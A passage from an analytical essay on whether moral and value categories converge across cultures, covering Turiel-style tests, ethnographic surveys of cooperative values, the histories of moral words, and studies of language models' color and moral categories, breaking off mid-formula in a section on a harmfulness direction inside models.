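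The argument from language is weak by itself, since Russian speakers have the concept of a hand without a separate word for it. Turiel's results are more direct evidence that people can draw a distinction without naming it, because a four-year-old can pass the test without knowing the word "moral". Researchers have found the same pattern in several nationalities and religious groups.

Some philosophers defend Turiel's category by comparing it to a natural kind such as gold. They argue that if judgments about typical moral offenses nearly always share certain features, and other judgments lack them, then psychologists have discovered a real category, whatever people call it. Victor Kumar adds that the features need not always occur together, which makes the proposal resemble Boyd's clusters of properties.

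This defense requires the two criteria to usually agree, and often they don't. Orthodox Jewish children said that breaking certain religious rules would be wrong whatever an authority said, but that it would not be wrong for people of other religions. American college students gave a similarly mixed answer about a breach of etiquette. Also, most of the studies that favor Turiel used schoolyard offenses. Two teams that asked about whipping, slavery and other wrongs committed by adults often did not find the expected pattern, although critics dispute their methods.

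In the Mongolian data, the test found hardly any conventional category to contrast with a moral one. Across the twelve stories, students judged an act wrong 430 times. They gave the full moral pattern in 329 of these cases, a mixed answer in 89, and the conventional pattern in only 12, none of which concerned the two breaches of etiquette. In nearly all the mixed answers, students said the act would be wrong whatever an authority said, but not in a country where everyone accepted it. The students may simply have been reluctant to take back a judgment they had just made.

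Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) found a similar gap among 566 people, mostly students, in Shenyang, China. 76 percent of participants thought being loud on a bus would be wrong even if their own society and the people they respected approved of it, but only 48 percent also thought it wrong in a country where everyone accepted it. Many participants seem to regard being quiet on buses as a serious obligation that binds only people who share their customs, and such a rule fits neither of Turiel's two categories.

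Machery may therefore be right that the sharp English distinction has a particular history, though a missing word doesn't prove it. In a talk summarized in *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), he also reported data against two other explanations of the boundary, Turiel's view that religion doesn't change it and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that religion widens it. The religious and non-religious students in Mongolia did not differ significantly in how often they gave moral answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unsettled whether Turiel's definition of morality holds across cultures.

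### Translation, students and stories

Buchtel and colleagues checked their translation with 47 bilingual students in Hong Kong. Of the 16 they asked to translate "immoral", 15 wrote *bu daode*, and all of the other 31 chose it over a word closer to "evil". But bilingual speakers can agree on a word's standard translation without using the two words for the same acts. The word alone also doesn't determine the answers. Students in Hong Kong and Beijing responded to the same Chinese word, but the Hong Kong students' examples were closer to those from Melbourne (a correlation of 0.58) than to those from Beijing (0.22). Hong Kong's moral education has both Confucian and Western roots, which may explain this.

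Turiel's test avoids the word "moral" but still needs a translation of "wrong", which Wierzbicka considers a product of English history. Participants can also misunderstand its questions. One Mongolian story described a woman using an old national flag to clean her toilet. When the researchers asked about a country where everyone accepts this, some students seem to have imagined a Mongolian abroad still using the Mongolian flag.

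Most of the participants were students, and comparing students could misstate how far whole populations differ. Haidt and colleagues asked people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about offenses designed to be harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. Poorer participants were more likely to treat these as moral offenses, and social class made a much bigger difference than city did.

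A handful of stories can also be a poor sample of the acts they are meant to represent. Theriault and Young (2018) call the mistake of overlooking this the "stimuli-as-fixed-effects" fallacy. Three of the stories used in Shenyang were meant to represent violations of purity. The one about not washing one's hands after using the toilet drew the full moral pattern from 82 percent of participants, the one about an old man's chopsticks from 33 percent, and the one about revealing clothes from 5 percent. A researcher who had used only one of these stories could have concluded either that Chinese students moralize purity or that they don't, depending on which one it was.

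### Starting from the Chinese word

In *"Bu Daode" Behavior in China and West*, Silius, Berniūnas and Dranseika (2017) object that most comparisons start with the English category and test how well other cultures fit it. Buchtel and colleagues partly avoided this by drawing their 26 acts from all five cities, so they asked Canadians about spitting, which they might otherwise have left out.

Three of the 21 stories in the Shenyang study were about spitting, cursing and being loud on a bus, acts that Chinese participants had earlier listed as typical of both *bu daode* and *bu wenming*. Three more concerned *xiao*, the traditional duty of reverence between children and parents. In four of these six stories, clearly more than half of the participants gave the full moral pattern, including 87 percent for spitting and 68 percent for not visiting one's parents. Of the nine stories about loyalty,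 authority and purity adapted from a list compiled with American participants, only the one about unwashed hands had a comparable result.

An American list would therefore have missed much of what these students condemn most firmly, and might have made them look less concerned with morality than they are. The researchers also asked why each act was wrong. Across all the stories, the best predictor of a moral answer was how uncultured the act seemed, ahead of how harmful it seemed. But starting from Chinese concepts doesn't guarantee agreement among Chinese participants. Only 4 percent gave the moral pattern for a decision not to have children, although having them is a traditional duty.

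One can also look for an English translation of *bu daode* in the lists that Dranseika and colleagues collected. The ten most common examples of *bu daode* include two from the American top ten for "immoral" (stealing and cheating) and three from the American top ten for "uncultured" (stealing, spitting and being loud). Neither word is a good match, and the difference is too small to favor "uncultured". A Chinese researcher who looked for *daode* in the United States could conclude that Americans have no such category.

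### Agreement about unprovoked harm

A community can condemn harm as firmly as any other even if harm isn't a central example of what its word for "immoral" means. Few Mongolians thought of killing or violence when they heard *yos surtakhuungui*, the opposite of *yos surtakhuun*, but nearly all the students who read about the punch called it wrong. In Shenyang, 95 percent gave the full moral pattern for laughing at a disabled person and 91 percent for killing a squirrel. So the idea that one shouldn't hurt others for no reason is a much better candidate for a convergent category than "moral" is.

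It is less clear how far this agreement extends. The participants all came from societies with schools, written laws and long contact with their neighbors, so these societies are not independent cases. In the story about the punch, the man acts "just for fun", which rules out most of the reasons people give for hitting each other. In Shenyang, agreement was lower for another story about harm, in which someone is hit with a ruler. Only 58 percent of participants there gave the full moral pattern.

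Communities may disagree mainly about what counts as a provocation or an excuse. To test this, researchers would have to keep the injury the same and vary who hits whom and why. The attacker could be a parent, a creditor or the brother of a murdered man, and the victim could be a child, a thief or a member of an enemy clan.

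## Ethnographic and historical records of moral vocabulary

Anthropologists who live in a community for a year or more can record who may hit whom, and for what reasons. Their books cover hundreds of societies, including many that no psychologist has tested, and historians can trace some moral words back for centuries. People in very different places approve of much the same broad kinds of cooperation. But their approval often depends on who is involved, and some moral words that seem basic to English speakers acquired their current meanings fairly recently.

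### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

The largest hand-coded survey of these books tests morality-as-cooperation, the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Game theorists distinguish several such problems. For example, two people may both gain by working together, or they may both want the same field and lose by fighting over it. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) derives seven kinds of conduct from these problems and predicts that people everywhere will consider them morally good.

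They chose a sample of 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies, and designed the sample to reduce Galton's problem. The archive has at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language had stayed in each society for more than a year. They searched for passages about ethics and norms and found 3,460 paragraphs in texts published between 1704 and 2009.

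Two of the researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven kinds of conduct as morally good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The table shows the final counts.

| Conduct | Example from the coding instructions | Paragraphs: good | Paragraphs: bad | Societies with a "good" paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
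| Respecting property | Not stealing from one's group | 218 | 1 | 54 |
| Helping kin | Caring for a frail relative | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | Going to war to defend it | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | Returning a favor, seeking revenge | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | Obeying those higher in rank | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Being brave | Withstanding pain | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | Meeting in the middle over a border | 17 | 0 | 9 |

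The one exception among 962 observations comes from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire a man who stole openly because it showed he wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk record approval of respecting property.

Many of the societies missing from the last column are probably missing because of gaps in the record, not because they disapproved, since the researchers found more of the seven kinds in societies with more paragraphs (a correlation of 0.43). For fairness, the nine recorded societies are only weak evidence that approval is universal. Even if 28 percent of the world's societies disapproved of dividing disputed resources, nine chosen at random would all approve about 5 percent of the time. For property, with 54 societies, the same calculation puts the limit on disapproving societies at about 5 percent rather than 28.

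Fairness was also the hardest category to code. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the third reader's agreement with the other two was 0.75 for property but only 0.14 for dividing resources. The third reader had counted all sharing, while the other two counted only sharing that settled or prevented a conflict. The three resolved their differences by discussion. They never disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed approval or disapproval, so the near absence of disapproval is a more reliable finding than the number of societies in each row.

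### A machine-read survey of 256 societies

Coding by hand is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to extend the survey to 196 more societies in the archive. They first listed English words and phrases for behaving well or badly in each of the seven ways, with help from five colleagues. They then added related words from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. This brought in many mistakes, such as synonyms for the male "member" in the list for group loyalty, so two of the researchers checked every entry. The finished lists for good conduct include "clan" under family, "gallant" under heroism and "split the difference" under fairness. (Heroism replaced bravery and now included generosity.)

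A program then counted how many of these words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs that the archive's indexers had labeled as about ethics. Alfano and colleagues checked the method against the earlier hand coding of 2,436 paragraphs. The method correctly predicted whether a paragraph expressed a given value about 80 percent of the time.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because most paragraphs don't express any given value. Hand coders had found family values in only 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs, so a program that labeled every paragraph "no" would have been right 94 percent of the time. The dictionary flagged 110 of the 138, but it also flagged 469 paragraphs in which the coders had found none. It can count a paragraph as expressing family values merely because the paragraph mentions a clan.

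These errors add up across a society. The program predicted fairness in 58 percent of the original 60 societies, while hand coding found it in 15 percent. In the 196 new societies, the program predicted fairness in 43 percent and each of the other six values in 69 to 88 percent. Alfano and colleagues assume that the program makes similar errors in both groups and conclude that the true figures are similar too. This is plausible because the two groups had similar proportions of moral words, but it means that the hand coding still provides most of the evidence.

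The proportions also differed little between world regions, which accounted for at most about 6 percent of the variation. Noise could explain part of this similarity, because a dictionary that often flags irrelevant paragraphs tends to make regions look alike. The method also can't distinguish "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad".

Some of the paragraphs describe apparent exceptions. One ethnographer writes that the !Kung San of southern Africa do not value fighting and that their heroes are healers. Another reports that Pashtun parents in Pakistan encourage children to steal and treat a successful theft as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as competition between values, in which, for example, admiration for courage outweighs respect for property. That interpretation fits the Pashtun case better than the !Kung case, because the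 !Kung seem simply not to admire fighters.

### Whose categories are they?

The seven categories came from game theory, not from people in the 60 societies. This matters a great deal for whether those people share a concept, though less for whether any of them condemn helping their relatives. People may praise one man for feeding his brother and another for settling a boundary dispute without thinking that the two acts have anything in common.

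Some of the approval that coders found may also have come from the English wording of the texts. Under the coding instructions, the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as moral approval. But "loyalty" is itself a word of praise, and the person who chose it was often a foreign ethnographer. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the archive is mostly in English and describes other people's morals secondhand. They recommend studying sermons, speeches and personal narratives in other languages.

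Proponents of one theory of morality say that it concerns what morality does, so it doesn't require any particular local form. They compare moral rules to eating utensils, which vary from place to place but all do the same job. Rai and Fiske (2011), in *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation*, defend their own theory similarly, by comparing it to physics. The physicist's concept of force doesn't match the everyday concept in any culture, but it explains motion better than everyday concepts do.

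This is a reasonable defense of a scientific theory. It also implies that the surveys aren't evidence of shared concepts, since people can use chopsticks or forks all their lives without a category that includes both. The surveys do support the claim that communities face similar needs and tend to approve of conduct that meets them. If Wierzbicka is right that every language can express GOOD, speakers everywhere could voice that approval without any word for fairness or loyalty.

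The broad categories can also hide large disagreements. Curry and colleagues observe that societies differed considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. A society with slaves and one without could both count as respecting property.

Critics of the first survey objected instead that the seven categories leave too much out. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed to rules about sex, the treatment of the dead and hitting people, none of which seems to be mainly about cooperation. Curry and colleagues replied that harm is not a basic moral category, because people condemn battery, approve of punishment and may be neutral about injuries in a fair contest. They also argued that many sexual rules can be explained by cooperation, since infidelity, for example, breaks an agreement between partners.

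Bloom also asked what would count against the theory. Curry and colleagues answered that they had looked for societies that condemned these kinds of cooperation and had found none. But under the theory, people can condemn one kind of cooperation when it interferes with a larger one, so its defenders can explain many exceptions after the fact. When two other critics mentioned the Indian taboo on killing cows, Curry and colleagues suggested that people may see the cow as a member of the family. Because the theory's explanations are so flexible, the counts are better evidence than the theory itself.

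### Obligations that depend on the relationship

The anthropologist Kenneth Read worked with the Gahuku-Gama of the Eastern Highlands of Papua New Guinea in the early 1950s. According to Busse's summary of Read's argument in *Morality and the concept of the market seller among Gahuku-Gama*, the Gahuku-Gama judged what a person owed someone by how the two were related, not from a fixed standpoint of universal obligation. In Read's account, killing a member of one's own tribe was wrong, while killing an enemy could be commendable. A coder who recorded only that the Gahuku-Gama condemn killing would have missed this distinction.

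Read connected this with how the Gahuku-Gama thought about people. In a passage Patching quotes in *Semantic Fields and Social Change*, he wrote that their idea of man allowed no clear distinction between "the individual and the status which he occupies". If so, they had no idea of a person, apart from status, to whom everyone owed the same duties. *Does the Concept of the Person Vary Cross-Culturally?* describes moral thinking tied to particular situations and social positions as widespread, so the Gahuku-Gama are not an isolated case.

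Whether a moral word applies can also depend on the relationship between the people involved. According to Prosocial World (2018), people on the Pacific island of Ifaluk regard taking from someone who is no richer than you as immoral and understand it as stealing. Taking from a richer person evidently need not count as stealing. An English speaker could agree with them that stealing is wrong and still disagree about whether taking from a richer person is stealing.

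Rai and Fiske built a general theory on observations like these. They propose four moral motives, which people everywhere share but apply to different relationships:

- Unity is the motive to protect and support one's group.
- Hierarchy requires deference to superiors, who must in turn lead and protect those below them.
- Equality calls for equal treatment and for returning favors in kind.
- Proportionality matches rewards and punishments to what people deserve.

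Rai and Fiske's paper opens with a Syrian woman whose brother stabbed her to death after a man had kidnapped and raped her. Her family celebrated that night. They argue that the relatives acted on a moral motive, however horrifying most Western readers find it, and had not simply lost control or made an error of judgment. In the strongest version of their theory, any act will seem right in some relationships and wrong in others.

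The man in the Mongolian story about the punch had no rank to uphold and no group to defend, so the students' condemnation of him fits both Rai and Fiske's theory and Turiel's. Rai and Fiske's claim about *any* act is hard to test, because someone can always propose another relationship.

A rule that depends on relationships can still be universal in the sense that it applies to everyone. Someone who thinks people must not kill members of their own tribe may think an enemy has the same duty toward members of the enemy's tribe. English speakers accept many rules of this form, such as the rule that parents must feed their own children. To find out whether the Gahuku-Gama thought this way, an ethnographer would have to ask what they thought of an enemy who betrayed his own side.

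### The moral words of the Tangu and the Navajo

Some ethnographers start from the words used by the people they study. Kenelm Burridge studied the Tangu, a people of Papua New Guinea. He thought their word *gnek* could be translated as "soul", "mind" or even "conscience", but he preferred to leave it untranslated. Patching used Burridge's work to reconstruct how the word's meaning had changed.

In earlier times, probably only a grown man had *gnek*, and he had to earn it by meeting his obligations as a father, husband, mother's brother and exchange partner. A man with no relatives could therefore hardly acquire it, however talented he was. The opposite of a man with *gnek* was a *ranguma*, who deliberately put himself outside the system of give and take. Burridge usually translated this word as "sorcerer", but noted that "criminal", "outlaw" or "villain" would sometimes be more accurate.

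The Tangu fit the survey's category of reciprocity less well than they first seem to, because they also disapproved of giving too much. A man could embarrass his exchange partners by offering more goods than they could match, and a man named Kwaling lost his standing because he was too good for his nearest rival. Alfano and colleagues' dictionary treats generosity as a form of heroism. They could reply that heroism and reciprocity conflicted here, but the central idea for the Tangu seems to have been equivalence, which makes giving too much and giving too little the same kind of failure.

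Christian missionaries apparently chose the Tangu word *gnek* to mean "soul". The word had referred to a quality that a man earned from other people, but it came to mean one that God gave to every man, woman and child. A later dictionary that translated *gnek* as "soul" would be accurate, but it would give the false impression that the Tangu had always had the Christian concept. The missionary use of the Tsimane word *juchaj* for "sin" could mislead in the same way. The older meaning of *gnek* is partly guesswork, however, because Burridge arrived after the missionaries.

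Even careful ethnographers can disagree about a single society. Alfano and colleagues quote one account in which the Navajo of the southwestern United States believe that every debt must be repaid and, outside close family, expect something in return for help. They also quote the philosopher John Ladd, who interviewed Navajo about their ethics and reported in 1957 that they consider help free and have no idea of a moral obligation to return it. A Navajo man once told Ladd, "Thanks, you can do it again some day", where an English speaker might say, "Thanks, I hope to do the same for you."

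The accounts may differ partly because the writers had different people in mind, since the first makes an exception for close relatives. The difference may also be partly conceptual. If people regularly help those who have helped them, an observer will see reciprocity whether those people think they owe the help or consider it a new act of kindness. Ladd's passage also shows why counting words is risky. It mentions gratitude and reciprocation to deny that there is any obligation, and a word count can't detect the denial.

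### How "right", "wrong" and "fair" got their meanings

The English word "right" comes from an Old English word that also meant "straight", and "wrong" comes from an Old Norse word for "crooked". Wierzbicka argued in *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006) that the modern pair reflects the importance English-speaking culture came to attach to reason and evidence. English speakers use the same two words for answers and for actions, so calling an act "wrong" suggests, more than calling it "bad" does, that one could show why. Speakers of many other European languages more often use their ordinary words for "good" and "bad" when judging actions.

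Her history explains why "wrong" can be hard to translate exactly, but parts of the idea also exist outside English. François asked whether the link between "straight" and "honest" extends beyond Western Europe. The Hebrew word *yashar* has both meanings. Hebrew is unrelated to English, but centuries of Bible translation make it hard to treat the two as independent. The Orokaiva of Papua New Guinea had less contact with European languages. In a 1930 study that Alfano and colleagues quote, the ethnographer F. E. Williams translated the Orokaiva word *igege* as "moral law" or "moral prohibition". It covered rules against stealing a man's vegetables, canoes and spears, or taking his dog to hunt. Williams thought the word showed a definite conception of right and wrong, but his examples would also fit a narrower word for respecting what belongs to others.

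"Fair" originally meant "beautiful" and later came to mean "free from bias". Wierzbicka considers the modern meaning a distinctively English idea, roughly that people may pursue their own goals as long as they follow rules everyone could accept, as players do in a game. She holds that other languages have no exact equivalent.

The best counterexample in the surveys comes from the Kapauku of western New Guinea, who call their idea of justice *uta-uta*, "half-half". The ethnographer who described it thought it very close to "equity". It is less clear whether it is also close to "fair", because English speakers call other things fair besides an equal split.

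Children's behavior is evidence that concern for fairness doesn't depend on having a word for it. In *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies* (2015), Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues offered pairs of children unequal shares of food and let one child in each pair accept the offer or reject it for both. In all seven societies, children came to reject offers that gave them less than the other child. Older children in only three of the societies also rejected offers that gave them more. Wierzbicka's "fair" covers both reactions. The dislike of getting less is a good candidate for something all people share, while the willingness to give up an unfair advantage seems to depend more on upbringing.

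People who share the word "fair" can still disagree about what is fair. Two of the commentators on Curry and colleagues describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another, and then both judged how to divide the earnings. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide them in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer.

### The late arrival of "a right"

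In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre claimed that no ancient or medieval language had an expression correctly translated as "a right" until near the end of the Middle Ages, and that Japanese still had none in the mid-nineteenth century. He meant rights that people have simply because they are human, not those that law or custom gives to a particular group. MacIntyre accepted that such rights could have existed without a word for them, but thought that nobody could then have known about them. He rejected them on the separate ground that every attempt to justify belief in them had failed.

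The historian Brian Tierney argued in *The Idea of Natural Rights* (1997) that church lawyers in the twelfth century were already using the Latin word *ius*, which usually meant "law" or "what is just", for a power that belongs to a person. Later church lawyers used this idea to argue that a starving person could rightfully take food from the rich. Tierney's evidence makes the concept two or more centuries older than MacIntyre thought, but Tierney still traces it to one tradition in Western Europe, so his evidence doesn't show that the concept is a convergent category.

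Other philosophers, including Alan Gewirth, replied that people can have the concept of a right and act on it without a single word for it. This reply works well for rights that depend on custom. If nobody may take an Orokaiva man's canoe without wronging him, he has something very like a right to it. The reply is less convincing for the rights MacIntyre meant, which every person holds against everyone else. If Read was correct about the Gahuku-Gama, nothing in their morality functioned as such a right.

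"A right" looks more like *yos surtakhuun*, a Mongolian term that began as a translation of "morality", than like "good". Japanese speakers adopted *kenri* for "a right" in the second half of the nineteenth century, as they translated Western law. People in nearly every country can now discuss human rights, but most of their communities did not develop the concept independently.

### Shared concerns with different weights

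Communities can recognize the same values and still reach opposite verdicts because they rank them differently. Curry and colleagues could record only whether a value was present, but they had the impression that some societies put family before the wider group while others did the reverse. Some insisted on revenge, while others thought keeping the peace was more important. The paragraphs they studied contained 18 explicit conflicts between the seven values, half of them between helping family and helping the group.

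Moral disagreements also occur within traditions. The philosopher David Wong notes that Confucius said a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is righteous rather than his father when the two conflict. Both thinkers valued justice and loyalty to parents, and both wrote in classical Chinese, so a difference in vocabulary can't easily explain their disagreement.

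Questionnaires can measure such differences more directly than ethnographies can. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Mohammad Atari, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues tested a new questionnaire in 25 populations. It is based on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgments draw on a few basic concerns. People rate how well statements such as "I think people who are more hard-working should end up with more money" describe them. An earlier version had one category for fairness, but the new data supported dividing it into equality and proportionality. The other four concerns are care, loyalty, authority and purity.

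The six concerns could be measured reasonably well across the populations, but people in different places gave them different weight. How the concerns related to each other also varied, including which were most strongly linked to the rest. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, so the questionnaire can't show that people would have chosen these six categories, and it could miss a concern like the Tangu dislike of giving too much.

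The split between equality and proportionality is especially relevant to value words because English speakers use "fair" for both. A translator could find a word in another language that also covers both and still mislead readers, if its speakers usually think of equal shares and English speakers think of what people have earned. Communities that weigh the same values differently can also apply different thick words to the same act. A manager who gives a job to a less qualified cousin has helped a relative and treated the other applicants unfairly. Two communities could both approve of helping relatives and condemn unfairness, but one could call the manager loyal and the other corrupt.

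## Tests of the categories that language models form

The people in all the studies described so far share human eyes, bodies and needs, any of which could explain why their categories agree. Large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, have none of these. If they form the same categories, the categories might not depend on being human. Researchers have tested this most carefully for color, where they can measure how well a model's categories match people's, and less directly for values. Some models form roughly human categories, but the match is much weaker evidence than it seems because the models learned from text that people wrote.

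### Naming the color chips

In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) asked 39 language models to name the 330 color chips of the World Color Survey, choosing one of fourteen English color words for each. The models received the chips one at a time in random order, each as three numbers giving the amounts of red, green and blue that a screen would use to display it. Models that can process images also did the task with colored squares.

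Gemini 2.0 and the largest version of Gemma 3 named the color chips much as American English speakers do, but many models produced no coherent categories. Larger models and models with extra training in following instructions tended to do better. Two models that failed to reproduce the English categories divided the colors somewhat like Mayoruna, an Amazonian language that probably appears very little in their training data. The survey covers 110 languages, so a resemblance to one of them could easily be a coincidence.

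Imel and Zaslavsky also tested the four best models with colors given in coordinates designed to match human vision, and all four did much worse. A learner that saw colors as people do should have found these coordinates at least as easy. The models' training data probably includes many web pages that pair screen codes with color names and far fewer that use the other coordinates, so the naming test partly measures how well a model has learned from such pages.

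### Passing on a made-up vocabulary

Imel and Zaslavsky tested whether models do more than repeat English categories by adapting an experiment by Xu, Dowman and Griffiths in which chains of people learned made-up color names from each other. A model first received a list of colors, written as numbers and labeled at random with made-up words such as "Tovo" and "Feglu", with six examples for each word. The numbers were described only as "features", so the list did not identify them as colors.

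The model then labeled all 330 chips with the made-up words. Each prompt included the model's ten most recent answers, as a rough substitute for short-term memory. A random sample of its labels became the examples for the next round, and a chain could run for 13 rounds. Each vocabulary had either two to six words, as in the human experiment, or fourteen.

The researchers ran these chains with Gemini 2.0 and large versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. With all four models, the vocabularies moved toward the information bottleneck frontier and became more like the survey's languages. Only Gemini's chains ended with vocabularies that covered the full human range of complexity, while the other three models' chains settled on simple vocabularies at the low end of that range. With four smaller models, 19 of 20 chains ended with one word that covered all the colors.

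A vocabulary with one word for everything also lies on the frontier, so a vocabulary can approach the frontier without being human-like. Rotating the categories around the circle of hues is a better test. Rotation made Gemini's final vocabularies significantly less efficient and less similar to human ones, but the results for the other models were inconclusive. In the fourteen-word condition, Gemini's vocabulary was also more human-like than that of a simple program that gives each color the label of the example with the closest numbers, while the other three models' vocabularies were less so.

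Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that Gemini has a learning bias toward efficient categories that goes beyond copying its training data. But Gemini may have recognized that the numbers represented colors and already learned from text which colors people treat as alike. That would also explain why it did better than a program that had only the numbers. Using made-up words removes the English names but not everything else a model learned from English, and the human experiment had the same weakness.

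A smaller experiment used images of circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. People have no standard names for these circles, but Gemini's categories still became more compact from round to round. The researchers call this result preliminary and have not yet tested whether the categories are efficient. All the models in the study are now old, so current models may not collapse to simple vocabularies.

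### Boundaries, typical cases and private conventions

A learner can get a category's boundary roughly right and still misjudge which members are typical. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, using 1,049 items in 34 everyday categories, such as birds and furniture, that psychologists had people rate in the 1970s. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. The researchers clustered these lists for more than 40 models and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best.

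The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so a model that shared this judgment might represent "robin" as closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. If the same is true of value words, a model could sort most acts correctly into cruel and not cruel but misjudge which cases are borderline.

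Shani and colleagues also report that the models balance compression against fine distinctions more efficiently than people do. They scored each set of categories on how many bits it uses and how much the items within a category differ, and the models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. But they measured those differences in each model's own representation, and their clustering method looks for groups whose items differ little in that representation. This gives the models a large advantage, much as a space based on human vision may have favored human categories in the color studies.

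Neural networks can also start with human categories and move away from them. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on the color words that English speakers used in a communication game. The networks then played the game in pairs, with a speaker naming one of three colors and a listener trying to pick it out. Playing raised their success rate from 87 to 94 percent but made their color categories much less convex. For each word, the researchers found the smallest convex region containing all the colors it names and calculated how much of that region the word covers. The average fell from 0.60 to 0.24, apparently because each pair developed its own conventions.

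The English speakers' words scored only 0.32, so the networks were less unusual than they first seemed. The researchers made the networks' categories more convex, raising their score to 0.37, by giving each speaker network 30 listeners and showing it rare color words more often in its initial training. But the centers of the categories were still almost as far from the human ones as before.

### Moral judgments in six languages

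Researchers have no equivalent of color chips for conduct, so they test models' values with written dilemmas. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models to judge dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Three of the four collections of dilemmas were translations, two from English and one from Chinese. The fourth came with judgments from native speakers of each language.

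How well the models matched people depended heavily on the language. On the native speakers' judgments, where a perfect match would score 1, the results were:

| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Some of this gap may reflect the models' weaker Hindi and Arabic. But on the Chinese collection, the models matched the Chinese answers slightly better when working in Russian or English than in Chinese. If switching to a language led a model to adopt the standards of its speakers, the match should have been closest in Chinese.

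The models' reasoning varied less across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues used a second model to score how prominent each of ten ethical theories was in the explanations Qwen 3.5 gave for its answers. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most prominent in every language except Hindi, where duty-based ethics came first. An expert who scored 40 of the explanations largely agreed with the second model. However, a model's explanation may not show how it reached its verdict.

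Neither the models' verdicts nor their reasoning matched the communities' values well. The native-language collection includes people's answers to the moral foundations questionnaire that Atari, Haidt and colleagues tested, and the researchers checked whether these values predicted the models' choices. Care did not predict the choices in any of the six languages, and no value predicted them in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Fairness had opposite effects in English and Spanish. Utilitarian reasoning was as prominent in Arabic, Chinese and Russian as in English and Spanish, although earlier research associates it with Western populations. The similarity in reasoning therefore probably reflects the models more than anything the six communities share.

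Farid and colleagues also searched the public training data of another model, OLMo 2, for phrases that appeared in its responses. Only about 3 percent of the text in its English responses matched the data word for word. Most of the matching web pages were in the same language as the response (97 percent for English and 89 percent for Chinese). The researchers conclude that similar moral ideas can emerge from different texts, which would come close to independent convergence. But their evidence of similar reasoning comes from a different model, Qwen. A Chinese response will also share phrases mostly with Chinese pages, even if texts in other languages shaped the judgment behind it.

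### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

When a model answers a Chinese question in Chinese, the language of the question or the language of its reasoning could change its verdict. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the two by also testing English stories with Chinese reasoning and Chinese stories with English reasoning. The stories were 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Nine models completed all four combinations of story language and reasoning language.

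On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language of the reasoning shifted the share of people a model condemned by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the story. The figures were almost the same for the Chinese dilemmas. Most models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese.

But for most models, changing the reasoning language reversed about as many individual verdicts as changing the story language. On the Chinese dilemmas, four models reversed more verdicts when the story language changed. This suggests that changing the reasoning language pushes verdicts mainly in one direction, while reversals caused by the story language partly cancel out.

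Li and colleagues estimated how strongly each moral concern, such as care or loyalty, predicted that a model would condemn someone. The rankings of these concerns were similar across the four combinations, with an average correlation of 0.88, and the main change was in how harshly the models judged. *GYROval* (2026) reports a similar pattern for eleven models. Their scores on two scales of cultural values shifted with the language, but the order of the models stayed largely the same. Human populations weight moral concerns differently, so a single model working in several languages may vary less than the communities that speak them.

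The leniency may not come from Chinese norms. The models' Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long as their English reasoning, so it may have covered fewer objections. Telling the models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the leniency without removing it. Bilingual people also tend to judge more leniently in a foreign language.

### One direction for harm in 23 languages

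Verdicts can't show whether a model uses the same internal category in every language. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, looked for one inside versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama. As a model processes a request $x$, it represents the request as a list of numbers $h(x)$, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers took harmful and harmless requests in ten languages that are common on the web, including English, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. They calculated the average point for the harmful requests, $\mu_H$, and for the harmless ones, $\mu_N$. The direction from one to the other is

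$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}$$

and the harmfulness score of any request is $s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$, which measures how far the request lies along that direction.

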